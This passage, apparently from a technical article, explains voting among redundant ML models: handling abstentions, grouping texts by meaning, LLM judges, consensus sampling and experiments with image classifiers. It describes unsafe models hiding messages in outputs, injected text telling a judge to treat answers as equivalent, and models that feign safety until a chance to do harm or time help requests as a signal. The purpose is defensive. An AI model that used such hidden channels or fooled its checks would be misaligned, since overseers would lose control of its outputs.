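The best tolerance is 2 metres if the penalty for a wrong output is 100, and 1.5 metres if it is 300. At 2 metres the voter accepts 285 more outputs than at 1.5 metres, and five of them (1.75%) are wrong. By the formula, the limit on that share is 2/101 (about 2%) when the penalty is 100 and 2/301 (about 0.7%) when it is 300.

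Different outputs may need different voting rules, because some errors do more harm than others. Missing a stop sign is worse than misreading a parking sign, so a designer might require all the models to agree before the system concludes that there is no stop sign, but accept a majority vote on parking signs. How harmful an abstention is also depends on what the system does next.

### After an abstention

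The simplest response is a safe default, such as stopping. A train can usually stop on the track, and TTTech Auto notes that a self-driving car can quickly reach a safe place such as an emergency lane. An aircraft in flight can do neither, so it needs a backup that can keep flying it.

Stopping abruptly can be dangerous for a car too, so designers often put milder responses first. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a car whose planners fail can continue along its last planned trajectory, which is usually enough for a brief failure. If that is no longer safe, the car switches to a fail-safe trajectory, and as a last resort it makes an emergency stop. The system doesn't check the emergency stop, because it would have no other response left if the check failed. The stop therefore has to be simple and predictable, and work without information about the surroundings.

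Even a simple default needs the right settings. *Mosaic* notes that an emergency stop at 4.05 metres per second squared, the limit for comfortable braking in a standard driving benchmark, is too gentle for a last resort. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 28 metres to stop at that rate, compared with about 14 metres at 8 metres per second squared.

A *consensus recovery block* combines voting with a recovery block, which runs a backup version when the main one fails an acceptance test. The combination is useful when a task has several right answers. If three programs return 2, 3 and 7 as a root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the voter finds no agreement. The system can then test each output by substituting it into the equation. This test accepts 2 and 3 and rejects 7, but image classifiers rarely have one as convenient.

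Agreement between versions can also serve as the acceptance test. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) observes that the recovery block and N-version programming then become the same. Afrin and Machida, in *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, built such a system to classify small photographs into 100 categories. Two fast networks run first. If they agree, the system returns their label. Otherwise, it runs a slower but more accurate vision transformer. In one design, the transformer's label is final. In the other, the system takes a majority vote among all three models and abstains if they all differ.

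The voting design gives the same outputs as running all three models every time, because two matching labels are a majority. With one set of models, it cut the average response time from 19.2 to 11.3 milliseconds. Afrin and Machida report a reliability of 0.934 for this design and 0.917 for the one in which the transformer decides. The two designs differ only on pictures where the voting design abstains, and letting the transformer answer those can't reduce the number of correct outputs. The 0.934 figure must therefore exclude the 3.9% of pictures on which the voting design abstained. Over all the pictures, the voting design was right on 89.7% and wrong on 6.4%.

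The transformer alone was right on 91.8% of the pictures and took 8.3 milliseconds, so the design in which it makes the final decision was slightly less accurate and slower. The voting design reduced wrong outputs from 8.3% to 6.4%. Adding a fourth model and requiring three to agree reduced them further, to 4.0%, but the system then abstained on 11% of the pictures.

A backup is more useful if it doesn't share the main system's faults. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses a voter among several AI perception models, backed up by a separate path of rule-based algorithms without AI. This protects the backup from errors in training data, though not from a blocked sensor if both paths rely on it. A backup may also run often. During more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco, the fallback layer of *SafetyNet* was in control for about 7.9% of the time. Developers have to test a fallback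 that runs this often as thoroughly as the main planner.

Human review works when a decision can wait, as it can for a medical scan but not for a braking car. Reviewers also make mistakes, and the disputed inputs are often the hardest ones. Suppose a person labels the undecided digits in the two-network experiment and gets 5% of them wrong. The mixed pair then has about 25 errors in 10,000, including the 17 that the networks agreed on and about eight from the reviewer. The similar pair also has about 25, but the reviewer labels only 30 images instead of 152. Abstaining can reduce errors only if whoever or whatever takes over is less likely to be wrong than the withheld output.

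## Agreement among models that generate text, images or code

When outputs are long, a voter that requires exact matches would abstain on nearly every input, even if every version were right, because each output involves so many small choices. Suppose a text has 20 places where either of two phrases would do, and each model picks one at random. Two models would then write the same text about once in a million runs. Similarly, two pictures of the same horse differ in almost every pixel, and two programs that do the same job can differ in every variable name.

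Designers therefore compare something simpler than the full output, such as a short final answer, the meaning of a text or the behaviour of a program. Errors in anything the comparison leaves out can go undetected.

### Short final answers

If a question has a short answer, each version can end its output with that answer in a fixed form, such as one letter for a multiple-choice question, and the voter compares only those final answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) applied this method to repeated answers from a single model. For most of the eight models it tested, it collected 20 answers to each question and returned the most common option. Such a vote removes only random errors, because all the answers come from one version.

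Extracting the answer can go wrong. A program that looks for the last capital letter will count "so it can't be B" as a vote for B, and a simple comparison will treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different. Voting also doesn't check the explanation. If two models recommend 250 mg of a drug, but one reached that figure by confusing pounds with kilograms and then making a second mistake that offset the first, the user may receive the faulty explanation along with the right dose.

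Agreement may also be a poor sign that an answer is right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied systems in which several models work towards a consensus on medical questions over several rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a randomly chosen right consensus had higher final agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on how the consensus had formed ranked the right one higher 69.6% of the time. Counter-evidence overturned 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. Models that see one another's answers are no longer isolated, so a voter should record each version's answer before any discussion starts.

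### Grouping texts by meaning

For longer answers, the voter can count texts with the same meaning as votes for the same output. The usual test is whether each text *entails* the other. One text entails another if the second follows from the first. "The train leaves at 6 pm from platform 4" entails "The train leaves at 6 pm", but the reverse isn't true.

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
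2. Take the next answer and test it for entailment, in both directions, against one representative of each group.
3. If it passes both tests for a group, add it to that group. Otherwise, start a new group.
4. After the last answer, return a member of the largest group if that group reaches the quorum.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes how Farquhar and colleagues used the first three steps in 2024 to detect when a single model is probably making things up. The fourth step turns the method into a vote.

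The grouping can depend on the order of the answers, for the same reason as when numbers are compared within a tolerance. *VISTA* (2026) avoids this by testing every pair and merging all answers linked by a chain of matches. But as with numbers, a long chain can put very different answers in one group, such as "a few days" and "a week or two".

The strictness of the entailment test sets the tolerance for differences between answers. *VISTA* instructs the language model that tests for entailment to ignore differences in wording or level of detail. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) also gives the model the question and has it choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Two answers match only if the model chooses "entailment" in both directions, so this stricter test will treat two correct answers as different if one includes an extra fact. The lenient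 test may match "take ibuprofen" with "take ibuprofen, up to 20 tablets a day", and the voter could then return the second text, although no other version supports the dose. Returning only the claims that a quorum of versions supports would prevent this, but the voter would have to split each text into claims and compare them one by one.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured how common tools handle such comparisons. They tested entailment models and *encoders*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar two texts are. Each average below comes from 1,000 pairs of answers.

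| Tool | Pair of answers | Mean similarity | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Two right answers of very different lengths | 0.29 | Yes |
| Entailment model | A right answer as a sentence and as a bare name | 0.27 | Yes |
| General-purpose encoder | A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | 0.91 | No |
| Internal representation of a language model | "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." | 0.87 | No |

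In a voter, the entailment models would cause false alarms. The encoders would miss errors, because they respond mainly to the topic and shared words, which hardly change when Madrid replaces Paris.

Hoche and colleagues trained a new encoder on repeated answers to the same questions, so that it would represent two right answers as more similar than a right and a wrong one. Using it in existing methods for predicting which answers are wrong improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. It also takes less computation because it processes each answer once, whereas testing every pair of five answers for entailment in both directions takes 20 runs. However, the training assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. If a question asks for one root of an equation with two roots, the encoder learns to treat legitimate disagreement as agreement.

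*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) checked automatic groupings against those of a human rater. Methods using an entailment model, a language model and an encoder scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

### Another model as the judge

A general language model can judge whether two outputs agree by following written instructions about which differences matter. When comparing recipes, it could ignore the order in which the cook chops the vegetables but not whether the chicken goes in raw. However, the judge makes its own errors. Suppose two versions, each right 90% of the time, fail independently, and all right answers are equivalent. If the judge calls 10% of equivalent pairs different, the system abstains unnecessarily on 8.1% of inputs. If the judge also calls 5% of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer equivalent,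 the system accepts such a pair on 0.9% of inputs, and a random choice between the two answers is wrong half the time.

The judge may make the same mistakes as the versions, especially if it comes from the same supplier. An answer can also contain text that works as an instruction to the judge, such as "treat the following answers as equivalent". Such text couldn't affect a program that only compares labels. Developers should therefore measure how often the judge wrongly merges and wrongly separates pairs of answers that people have labelled, including some pairs written to mislead it.

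### Grouping programs by behaviour

With code, the voter can run every program on the same test inputs, group the programs whose outputs all match, and return one from the largest group. Programs can then count as agreeing even if their wording and structure differ.

Random tests can easily miss a rare difference. A program that fails on just under 1% of inputs, like the worst one in Knight and Leveson's experiment, would match a correct one on all of 200 random tests about 14% of the time, and a program that fails on 71 inputs in a million would do so almost 99% of the time. Tests at the boundaries of the specification, such as three points on a straight line, find more of these faults, but they are unlikely to expose a program that deletes files only when it receives one particular password.

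The grouping can also separate correct programs. If the specification asks for a list of customers without specifying an order, two correct programs may return different lists. Tests generated by another model may use inputs that the specification rules out, such as an empty list for a program that computes an average, and then there is no correct behaviour for the programs to agree on. Matching outputs also don't show that two programs are equally fast or that neither leaks data.

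Choosing one program means relying on its behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Running all the programs and voting on each real input, as Ron and colleagues did, takes more computation but can mask a fault that testing missed.

### Consensus sampling

All these comparisons examine finished outputs, but some harmful outputs look the same as harmless ones. A picture can carry a secret message (steganography), and a long program can hide a security hole that no inspection is sure to find. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a voting method that instead compares how likely each model was to produce the output. Many generative models allow this probability to be calculated because they build an output from small units called tokens and give a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output. A person looking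 at a drawing of a cat could not calculate the probability of having drawn exactly that cat, as Kalai (2025) points out in a talk of the same title. If one model wrote a text and another would have written it with almost the same probability, returning the text is about as safe as using the other model.

The method uses k models and two settings. The designer assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without having to know which, and allows at most R rounds. Each round works as follows:

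1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it produce an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these probabilities.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest, divided by the mean of all k.

If the system accepts y, it returns it. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Take three models, A, B and C, with s = 2 and R = 3. They can produce two harmless outputs, a and b, and an unsafe one, u.

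| Output | A | B | C | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 75% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

Choosing a model at random and returning its output would give u 30% of the time. Consensus sampling never returns u, because A and B would never produce it. Each round returns a with probability 0.333 × 0.75 = 0.25 and b with the same probability, so half of all rounds end without an output. The system abstains if all three rounds end this way, which happens with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%.

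With s = 3, the two means would be equal and the system would accept everything, including u. With s = 1, the system would accept only a, because C gives b no probability, and it would abstain 73% of the time. A smaller s protects against more unsafe models but lets each of them block more outputs.

### The bound on risk

Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and let a model's *risk* be the probability that it produces an output in U. Consensus sampling guarantees that the probability of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the mean risk of the s safest models.

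To prove it, write f(y) for the mean of all k probabilities of y and g(y) for the mean of the s smallest. One round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability

f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

The probability that one round returns an unsafe output is therefore the sum of g(y) over U. For any output y, g(y) is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y, so it is at most the mean probability that the s lowest-risk models assign to y. Summing over U shows that the chance of an unsafe output in one round is at most the mean risk of those s models. There are at most R rounds, so the total chance of an unsafe output is at most R times that mean risk.

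The proof never uses the contents of U, so nobody has to define or recognise an unsafe output. In the example, A and B have no risk, so the bound is zero. If both gave u a probability of 0.001, taken from their probabilities for a and b, the bound would be 0.3%, and the system would return u about 0.17% of the time.

The bound is useful only against harms that safe models almost never produce. Kalai suggests that people can get around the safety training of today's models perhaps 5% of the time, and multiplying that by ten leaves no useful guarantee. But an honest model is so unlikely to hide a particular 20-digit number in a picture that a factor of ten makes no practical difference.

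Kalai and colleagues also limit how much an unsafe model can communicate. The procedure behaves as if the safe models produced R outputs and the other models could influence only which of those outputs the system returns, or whether it abstains. These R + 1 possibilities can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3, this is two bits per response, so reliably sending a 67-bit number would take at least 34 responses. The limit applies to each request separately, so an adversary could communicate more by using many requests.

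The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum of g(y) over all outputs. Z depends on the *overlap* between models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities, so A and B overlap by 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. With three models and s = 2, Z is at least half the overlap of the two safe models, whatever probabilities the third model assigns. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same worst-case risk abstains less often.

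### What the first experiments tested

One experiment used strings of 64 zeros and ones. One safe source chose every bit at random, another had a 52% chance of choosing a 1 for each bit, and an unsafe source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly because safe sources are less likely to produce them by chance. A given one-bit message appears in half of all random strings, while a given 16-bit message appears in only one in 65,536.

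The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates pictures token by token. For each of 30 prompts, one of three sources hid an invented credit card number in its picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 such pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

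This was a favourable test because both ordinary sources were the same model and overlapped completely. The unsafe source was easy to spot, since it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture 0. Even so, its zeros made Z about one half, so the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, close to those Kalai and colleagues observed.

### Small overlap between language models

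Consensus sampling builds on a method for preventing models from copying protected works. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) splits the training data in two, trains a model on each half, and samples outputs in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If a protected text appears in only one half, the other model will give it almost no probability. But the paper's experiments showed that the output distributions of ordinary language models may overlap very little, even when developers train the models in the same way.

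Small differences in style are enough to cause this. Suppose one model uses an optional comma 60% of the time and another uses it 40% of the time. If each choice is independent, their overlap is 80% for a single comma, about 15% for a text with 50 such commas, and about 0.4% for a text with 200. In practice, a model tends to continue the style it started with, which may slow the decline. If the overlap is 0.4% and a third model never produces the same texts as the other two, consensus sampling would abstain about 98% of the time after ten rounds.

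Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested the method on language models after fine-tuning, a shorter second stage of training. They taught two models to end their responses with a joke and to start them with different prefixes, "Eagle:" for one and "Topaz:" for the other. Consensus sampling abstained on every request, because neither model would have written the other's prefix. In another test, they trained five models on harmful medical advice and one on sound advice. With s = 1 and R = 20, the system answered 89 of 320 medical requests and gave harmful advice in two of them.

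The assumed number of safe models, s, made a large difference. With one harmful model and three sound ones, the system answered 2 of 80 medical requests when s was 1. When s was 3, it answered 78, one of them harmfully. But the three sound models were trained on the same data with different random seeds, so they overlapped far more than models from separate developers would. Designers therefore face a conflict, because models must differ to avoid sharing faults but must resemble one another closely for consensus sampling to return anything.

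### Ways to increase overlap

The simplest solution is to restrict the output. If a model can answer only yes or no, or must give a chemical formula, it has few harmless ways to differ from the others. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could supply short hints to a small, trusted model, which would write the response. Outputs from different systems would share the small model's style, but an unsafe hint could still influence them.

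Narang and colleagues instead check agreement at each token. Their simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any model gives each next token, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from them. When the models disagree about a prefix, the system can skip it and continue with words they share. In the joke experiment, 305 of 320 responses ended with a joke and none had a prefix. A stricter rule changes the original model's probability for a token only if fine-tuning moved that probability in the same direction in every model. In the test with five harmful models and one sound one, the stricter rule produced answers to all 320 medical requests, and five of them were harmful, compared with 22 under the simpler rule.

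But the rescaling weakens the guarantee. If the models overlap by 98% at every token, an output of 100 tokens can be up to 7.5 times (1/0.98¹⁰⁰) as likely as under the safest model. With an overlap of 90%, the factor is about 38,000.

Requiring every model to support a token also removes useful behaviour that one model never learned. When only three of four models had learned to add a joke, this rule produced no jokes in 128 responses, while a quorum of three produced 104. But the same quorum gave harmful medical advice in 36 of 80 responses when three of the four models were harmful. Narang and colleagues also tried matching by meaning when one model introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:". The number of responses with a joke rose from 5 to 111 out of 128, though these labels are much easier to match than two differently written explanations would be.

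### Reliable consensus sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, proposed a version that never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it selects up to s rejected outputs, choosing those with the highest chances of acceptance. It then sums the k − s largest probabilities that the models give each selected output, and returns the output with the largest sum.

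This last step can bring back an output that consensus sampling would have blocked. In the example with models A, B and C, it runs in the 12.5% of cases where all three rounds fail. If at least two of the three rejected outputs are u, then u is a finalist, and it wins because C's probability of 0.9 is the highest in the table. So instead of abstaining in 12.5% of cases, the system returns the unsafe output u in 8.1% and a harmless output in 4.4%.

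The bound on risk has a second term to account for this:

R × (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the last step returns an unsafe output. Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, but that may take many rounds. If Z is 0.002, as in the example with commas, reducing (1 − Z)ᴿ to 1% takes about 2,300 rounds, and the first term is then 2,300 times the safe models' risk. The guarantee is weakest for the models on which consensus sampling would usually abstain.

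The experiments in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* used probabilities from three small language models to represent safe models and altered versions of them to represent unsafe ones. The table averages three conditions, including one in which the unsafe models colluded. The last row is 100% minus the first two rows.

| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|
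| Response from a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| Abstention | 75.8% | 0% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 11.7% | 22.6% |

The repair gives six times as many responses from safe models, but also almost twice as many from unsafe ones. Under the cost rule for abstentions, if false alarms do no extra harm, the repair is worthwhile only when a response from an unsafe model is less than about seven times as bad as an abstention. That may be true of a chatbot, but probably not of a system that writes security software. The figures count responses by the model that produced them, whether or not the responses were harmful.

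Both methods need the probability that each model assigns to another model's output, which many commercial services don't provide. Cui and colleagues suggest having each model score the outputs instead. An unsafe model could then give a false score, and the proof for consensus sampling would no longer apply.

### Asking for help when models disagree

An agent that abstains in the middle of a task still needs a next action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that learns to imitate a person and lets that person choose the action when its models of the person disagree. The agent starts with many models of how the person might act and gives more weight to those that have predicted the person's actions well. At each step, it considers only the models with enough weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these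 models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person for help.

Suppose two models remain. One predicts that the person will brake with probability 0.7 and steer with probability 0.3, and the other predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The agent uses the lower probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.4, steers with probability 0.3, and asks the person to take over with the remaining 0.3. The copyright work uses the same minimum rule but rescales the probabilities instead of asking a person. The agent can take a harmful action only if every model still under consideration gives that action some probability.

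Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The agent began with about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs. They also proved that requests become rarer over time, and that events the person would almost never cause remain unlikely. But the bound on requests is extremely loose, exceeding 10⁵⁰ for the travel agency with equal starting weights.

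The proofs assume that one of the models describes the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Critics worry about cases where every model is right about some of the employee's habits and wrong about others. A harmless model that fails to predict a sudden interest in seafood could lose so much weight that the agent stops considering it. If all the remaining models would imitate the employee only until a chance to do harm arose, they could then agree on a harmful action, and the agent wouldn't ask. Defenders reply that gaps in knowledge should affect harmless and harmful models equally. This is somewhat reassuring if the agent searches all reasonable models, but a practical search may not find the harmless ones.

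Another objection is the amount of computation required. A neural network normally gives one set of predictions, so comparing 100 models could mean training and running 100 networks. If they are retrained copies of one design, they may also share the same flaw. Defenders hope to extract several different models from a single network, but the proofs don't show how to do this.

The requests could also cause harm. A harmful model could disagree with the others at a particular moment to trigger a request when the person is distracted, or to send a signal through the timing. Defenders answer that such a model loses weight after a wrong prediction, so it can't do this often, and that adding requests at random would disguise the timing. Critics reply that even a small channel for signals may be unsafe.

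When an agent is driving, a passenger who has just looked up from a book can't take over halfway through a swerve. A warning a few seconds earlier would help, but the agent would have to predict when it will be uncertain, and some warnings would be false alarms. Someone would also have to remain available indefinitely, because the proofs show only that requests for help become rare.

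## Checking that the vote beats the best single model

After training several versions and choosing a voting rule, a developer still has to check whether the vote does better than the most accurate single version. For three classifiers, this means counting two kinds of input in labelled data kept out of training.

### The two counts to compare

Call the best model A and the other two B and C. If A is wrong and the other two are right, a majority vote corrects A's error. If A is right and the other two are wrong, the vote loses a correct answer. On every other input, A and the vote both succeed or both fail. Therefore

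failures of the vote = failures of A − inputs where only A is wrong + inputs where only A is right.

Machida showed in 2019 that the vote beats the best model only if that model is wrong alone more often than it is right alone.

Machida tested majority voting on 10,000 handwritten digits with three kinds of classifier, all trained on the same 60,000 examples. A convolutional network made 109 errors. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made 293, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the classes, made 296. If their failures had been independent, the network would have been the only one wrong on about 103 digits and the only one right on about nine, and the vote would have failed on about 15. The network was actually the only one wrong on 20 digits and the only one right on 104, so the vote corrected 20 of its errors and added 104, failing on 109 − 20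 + 104 = 193 digits.

The two weaker models caused most of the damage. They both failed on the same 170 digits, about 20 times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent, and on 104 of those they outvoted or blocked a network that had the right answer.

The overlaps in Machida's results give the same counts for two other sets of models. One is three neural networks with different architectures, and the other is the first three methods applied to 2,520 pictures of Belgian traffic signs.

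| Versions | Best model's failures | Only the best model wrong | Only the best model right | Vote's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three learning methods | 109 | 20 | 104 | 193 |
| Digits, three neural networks | 89 | 26 | 27 | 90 |
| Traffic signs, three learning methods | 130 | 9 | 109 | 230 |

The three networks did better than the three methods because they were closer in accuracy, with 89, 109 and 155 errors. Even so, their vote did not beat the best network, though it came within one error of it.

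Machida counts the vote as failing whenever two versions are wrong, even if they give different wrong labels. If the correct label is 7 and the outputs are 7, 4 and 9, a voter with a quorum of two abstains, and Machida counts this as a failure. The 193 failures therefore include both abstentions and wrong outputs, and Machida's counts don't separate them. If at least 85 of the 193 were abstentions, the vote would have returned fewer wrong outputs than the network's 109. For a system with a safe response to an abstention, the developer should count the two separately and weigh each by how serious its consequences are.

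The vote fails nearly twice as often as the best of the three digit classifiers, but a comparison with their average would have hidden this. The classifiers have an average reliability of 0.977. The vote has 0.981, and would have 0.9985 if the classifiers failed independently. The measure in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* therefore gives the vote a positive score, about 18% of the expected gain.

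### Coverage and certainty

Machida's certainty measure is the share of test inputs that every version gets right. Its counterpart, *coverage*, is the share that at least one version gets right. A developer can calculate both before choosing a voting rule. For a single model, both equal its accuracy. For the three models that classify digits, coverage was 99.34% and certainty was 95.61%, while the network alone was 98.91% accurate.

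Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one version is right, so it is the highest accuracy any rule could reach by picking one of the versions' outputs. Certainty is the share of inputs on which a voter that requires unanimity would return the right label. The accuracy of a majority vote always falls between the two, and it drops further below coverage the more often the right answer is in the minority.

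Adding a version can never lower coverage, so high coverage is a poor reason to add one. The Belgian signs included 45 stop signs. One convolutional network missed three of them, a larger one missed four, and a simple fully connected network missed none, so coverage was 100%. But both convolutional networks failed on the same two signs, so a majority vote would have failed on those two. The fully connected network alone would have beaten the vote on stop signs, although it was the worst of the three on traffic signs overall, with 247 errors.

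Altered copies of the input can greatly reduce certainty. Machida gave one network 45 stop signs, each in its original form and in shifted, rotated and noisy copies. Coverage stayed at 93.3%, the same as for the originals alone, while certainty fell to 28.9%. The copies corrected none of the network's errors on the originals, and a voter that required all four outputs to match would have returned the right label for only 13 signs.

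Nagao and Machida extended both measures to object detection, where the usual accuracy score can't be calculated until someone has picked a voting rule. Across their three-version systems, coverage was correlated with accuracy when the voter kept objects found by any version or by a majority, and certainty was correlated with accuracy when it required all versions to agree. The gap between coverage and certainty had correlations of 0.34 and 0.40 with accuracy under the first two rules, so it accounted for only about 11 to 16% of the variation. These measures can shorten a list of candidates, but the developer still has to test the chosen rule.

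### Making the comparison fair

A developer needs to choose the best single model and the best vote on one set of data and compare them on another, because the top score in the first set is partly luck. If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 95% and make errors independently, the highest-scoring one will get about 96.3% on a test of 1,000 inputs. Luck also inflates the best vote's score, and there are more votes to choose from, since 20 models can form 1,140 groups of three.

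1. Use one part of the held-out data to choose the best single model, the versions and the voting rule.
2. Run the best model and the vote on the other part, and pick out the inputs on which their outputs differ.
3. Among these, count the inputs that only the vote gets right and those that only the best model gets right.
4. Divide the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum.

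If the two systems were equally good, the result would lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. For the three digit classifiers, it is (20 − 104) / √124, or about −7.5, so the vote's lower accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the three neural networks, it is about −0.1, so the test doesn't show a difference between the vote and the best model.

This procedure works for any number of versions and any voting rule. It also requires fewer labels, because inputs on which the vote and the best model give the same output can't affect which is more accurate. A developer with a million unlabelled pictures could run both systems on all of them and pay people to label only those on which the outputs differ.

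The vote can beat the best single model overall and still do worse on the inputs that matter most. The developer should repeat the counts for the most harmful errors, such as missed stop signs, and for conditions such as snow or darkness. The best single model may differ between conditions.

When nobody knows which version is best, voting can reduce the risk of choosing a bad one. When Ron and colleagues ran their 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs, the average program failed 387 times and the average three-version vote failed 131 times. But 27 of the programs never failed, so no vote could beat the best one, and anyone with the test results would have used one of the 27. A developer without the results, choosing at random, would have had a 56% chance of picking a program that never failed and a 68% chance of picking a group of three whose vote never failed. The worst program failed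 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group's vote.

Machida makes a similar case for voting in a new environment, where past accuracy may be a poor guide to which model will do best. In the digit experiment, the vote was worse than the best model but clearly better than either of the others.

### Experiments with image classifiers

In *NV-DNN*, an early experiment with neural networks, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested whether separately trained models would avoid failing on the same inputs. They varied the training process, the network and the data, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They found that the combined systems tolerated faults better, and that versions trained on independent data shared the fewest faults. However, a vote among such versions may still not beat the best single model, because versions trained on less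 data may also be less accurate.

*Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) compares the vote with the best single network. The researchers damaged training sets by mislabelling, repeating or removing a random share of the examples. They trained seven networks with different architectures on the same damaged data, then took the networks' majority vote on undamaged test pictures. They ran each configuration 20 times. Each cell in the table gives the vote's accuracy followed by that of the best single network.

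| Training data | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.79%, 99.00% | 90.28%, 92.77% | 92.40%, 94.74% |
| 30% repeated | 98.75%, 98.96% | 86.93%, 84.57% | 92.02%, 93.21% |
| 30% removed | 98.68%, 97.05% | 82.02%, 79.35% | 88.26%, 86.43% |
| 30% mislabelled | 97.62%, 95.29% | 79.93%, 72.69% | 91.61%, 89.02% |

With undamaged data, the vote did worse than the best single network on all three tasks. With missing or mislabelled examples, it did better on all three, by up to 7.2 points. The baseline was demanding because it was whichever network turned out best under each kind of damage, which a developer couldn't have known in advance.

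The mislabelling was random, however, which probably helped the vote. Random wrong labels don't push networks towards any particular wrong answer, so different networks tend to make different mistakes. In one case, with half the labels wrong, four of the seven networks misread a 70 km/h sign, and each gave a different answer. Voting would probably not have protected against a systematic labelling mistake, such as marking every 70 sign as an 80.

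Chan and colleagues also report that the vote lost less accuracy from damage than the individual networks did. That comparison is less fair because they measured the vote's loss on a set with fewer hard pictures. They measured each network's loss on the pictures it had classified correctly after clean training, but the vote's loss only on pictures that all seven had classified correctly.

Adding more versions brought diminishing gains. The researchers measured how much more the networks' labels varied when the majority was wrong than when it was right, which indicates how well disagreement can warn of an error. This measure improved more from three networks to five than from five to seven, partly because the researchers added the most resilient networks first.

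By 2024, a single pretrained transformer could outperform votes that included it. On CIFAR-10, Afrin and Machida reported a reliability of 0.9869 for a vision transformer alone and 0.9867 for the best three-model vote. On the 100-category photographs described earlier, the best three-model vote had the higher reported reliability, 0.934 against 0.918, but the 0.934 excludes abstentions. The table gives counts for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, adjusted to include abstentions.

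| System | Right | Wrong | No output | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer alone | 9,869 | 131 | 0 | 7.6 ms |
| Best vote among three models | 9,837 | 133 | 30 | 21.4 ms |
| Four models, at least three must agree | 9,738 | 81 | 181 | 25.2 ms |

The three-model vote was worse than the transformer in every column. The four-model vote prevented 50 wrong outputs and added 181 abstentions, so it is better only if a wrong output is more than about 3.6 times as bad as an abstention. Running the transformer only when the other models disagreed, as in a recovery block, gave the same outputs as the votes. This took 13.0 milliseconds with three models and 17.3 milliseconds with four, which is still much slower than the transformer alone.

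The designs that use the transformer's answer to settle every disagreement never abstain, so their accuracy can be compared directly with the transformer's. Afrin and Machida tested eight such combinations across the two sets of photographs. Two beat the transformer, one by two pictures in 10,000 and the other by 24. By the test above, a lead of 24 is more than chance would usually produce only if there are fewer than 144 pictures that one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

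### Experiments with simulated vehicles

A classifier's errors matter in a vehicle only if they change how it drives, and researchers have used simulators to test whether they do. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) tests up to three object detectors in a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The detectors were the small, medium and large versions of YOLOv5, a widely used family of models. The researchers replaced some of a detector's weights with random values to imitate a hardware fault or an attack.

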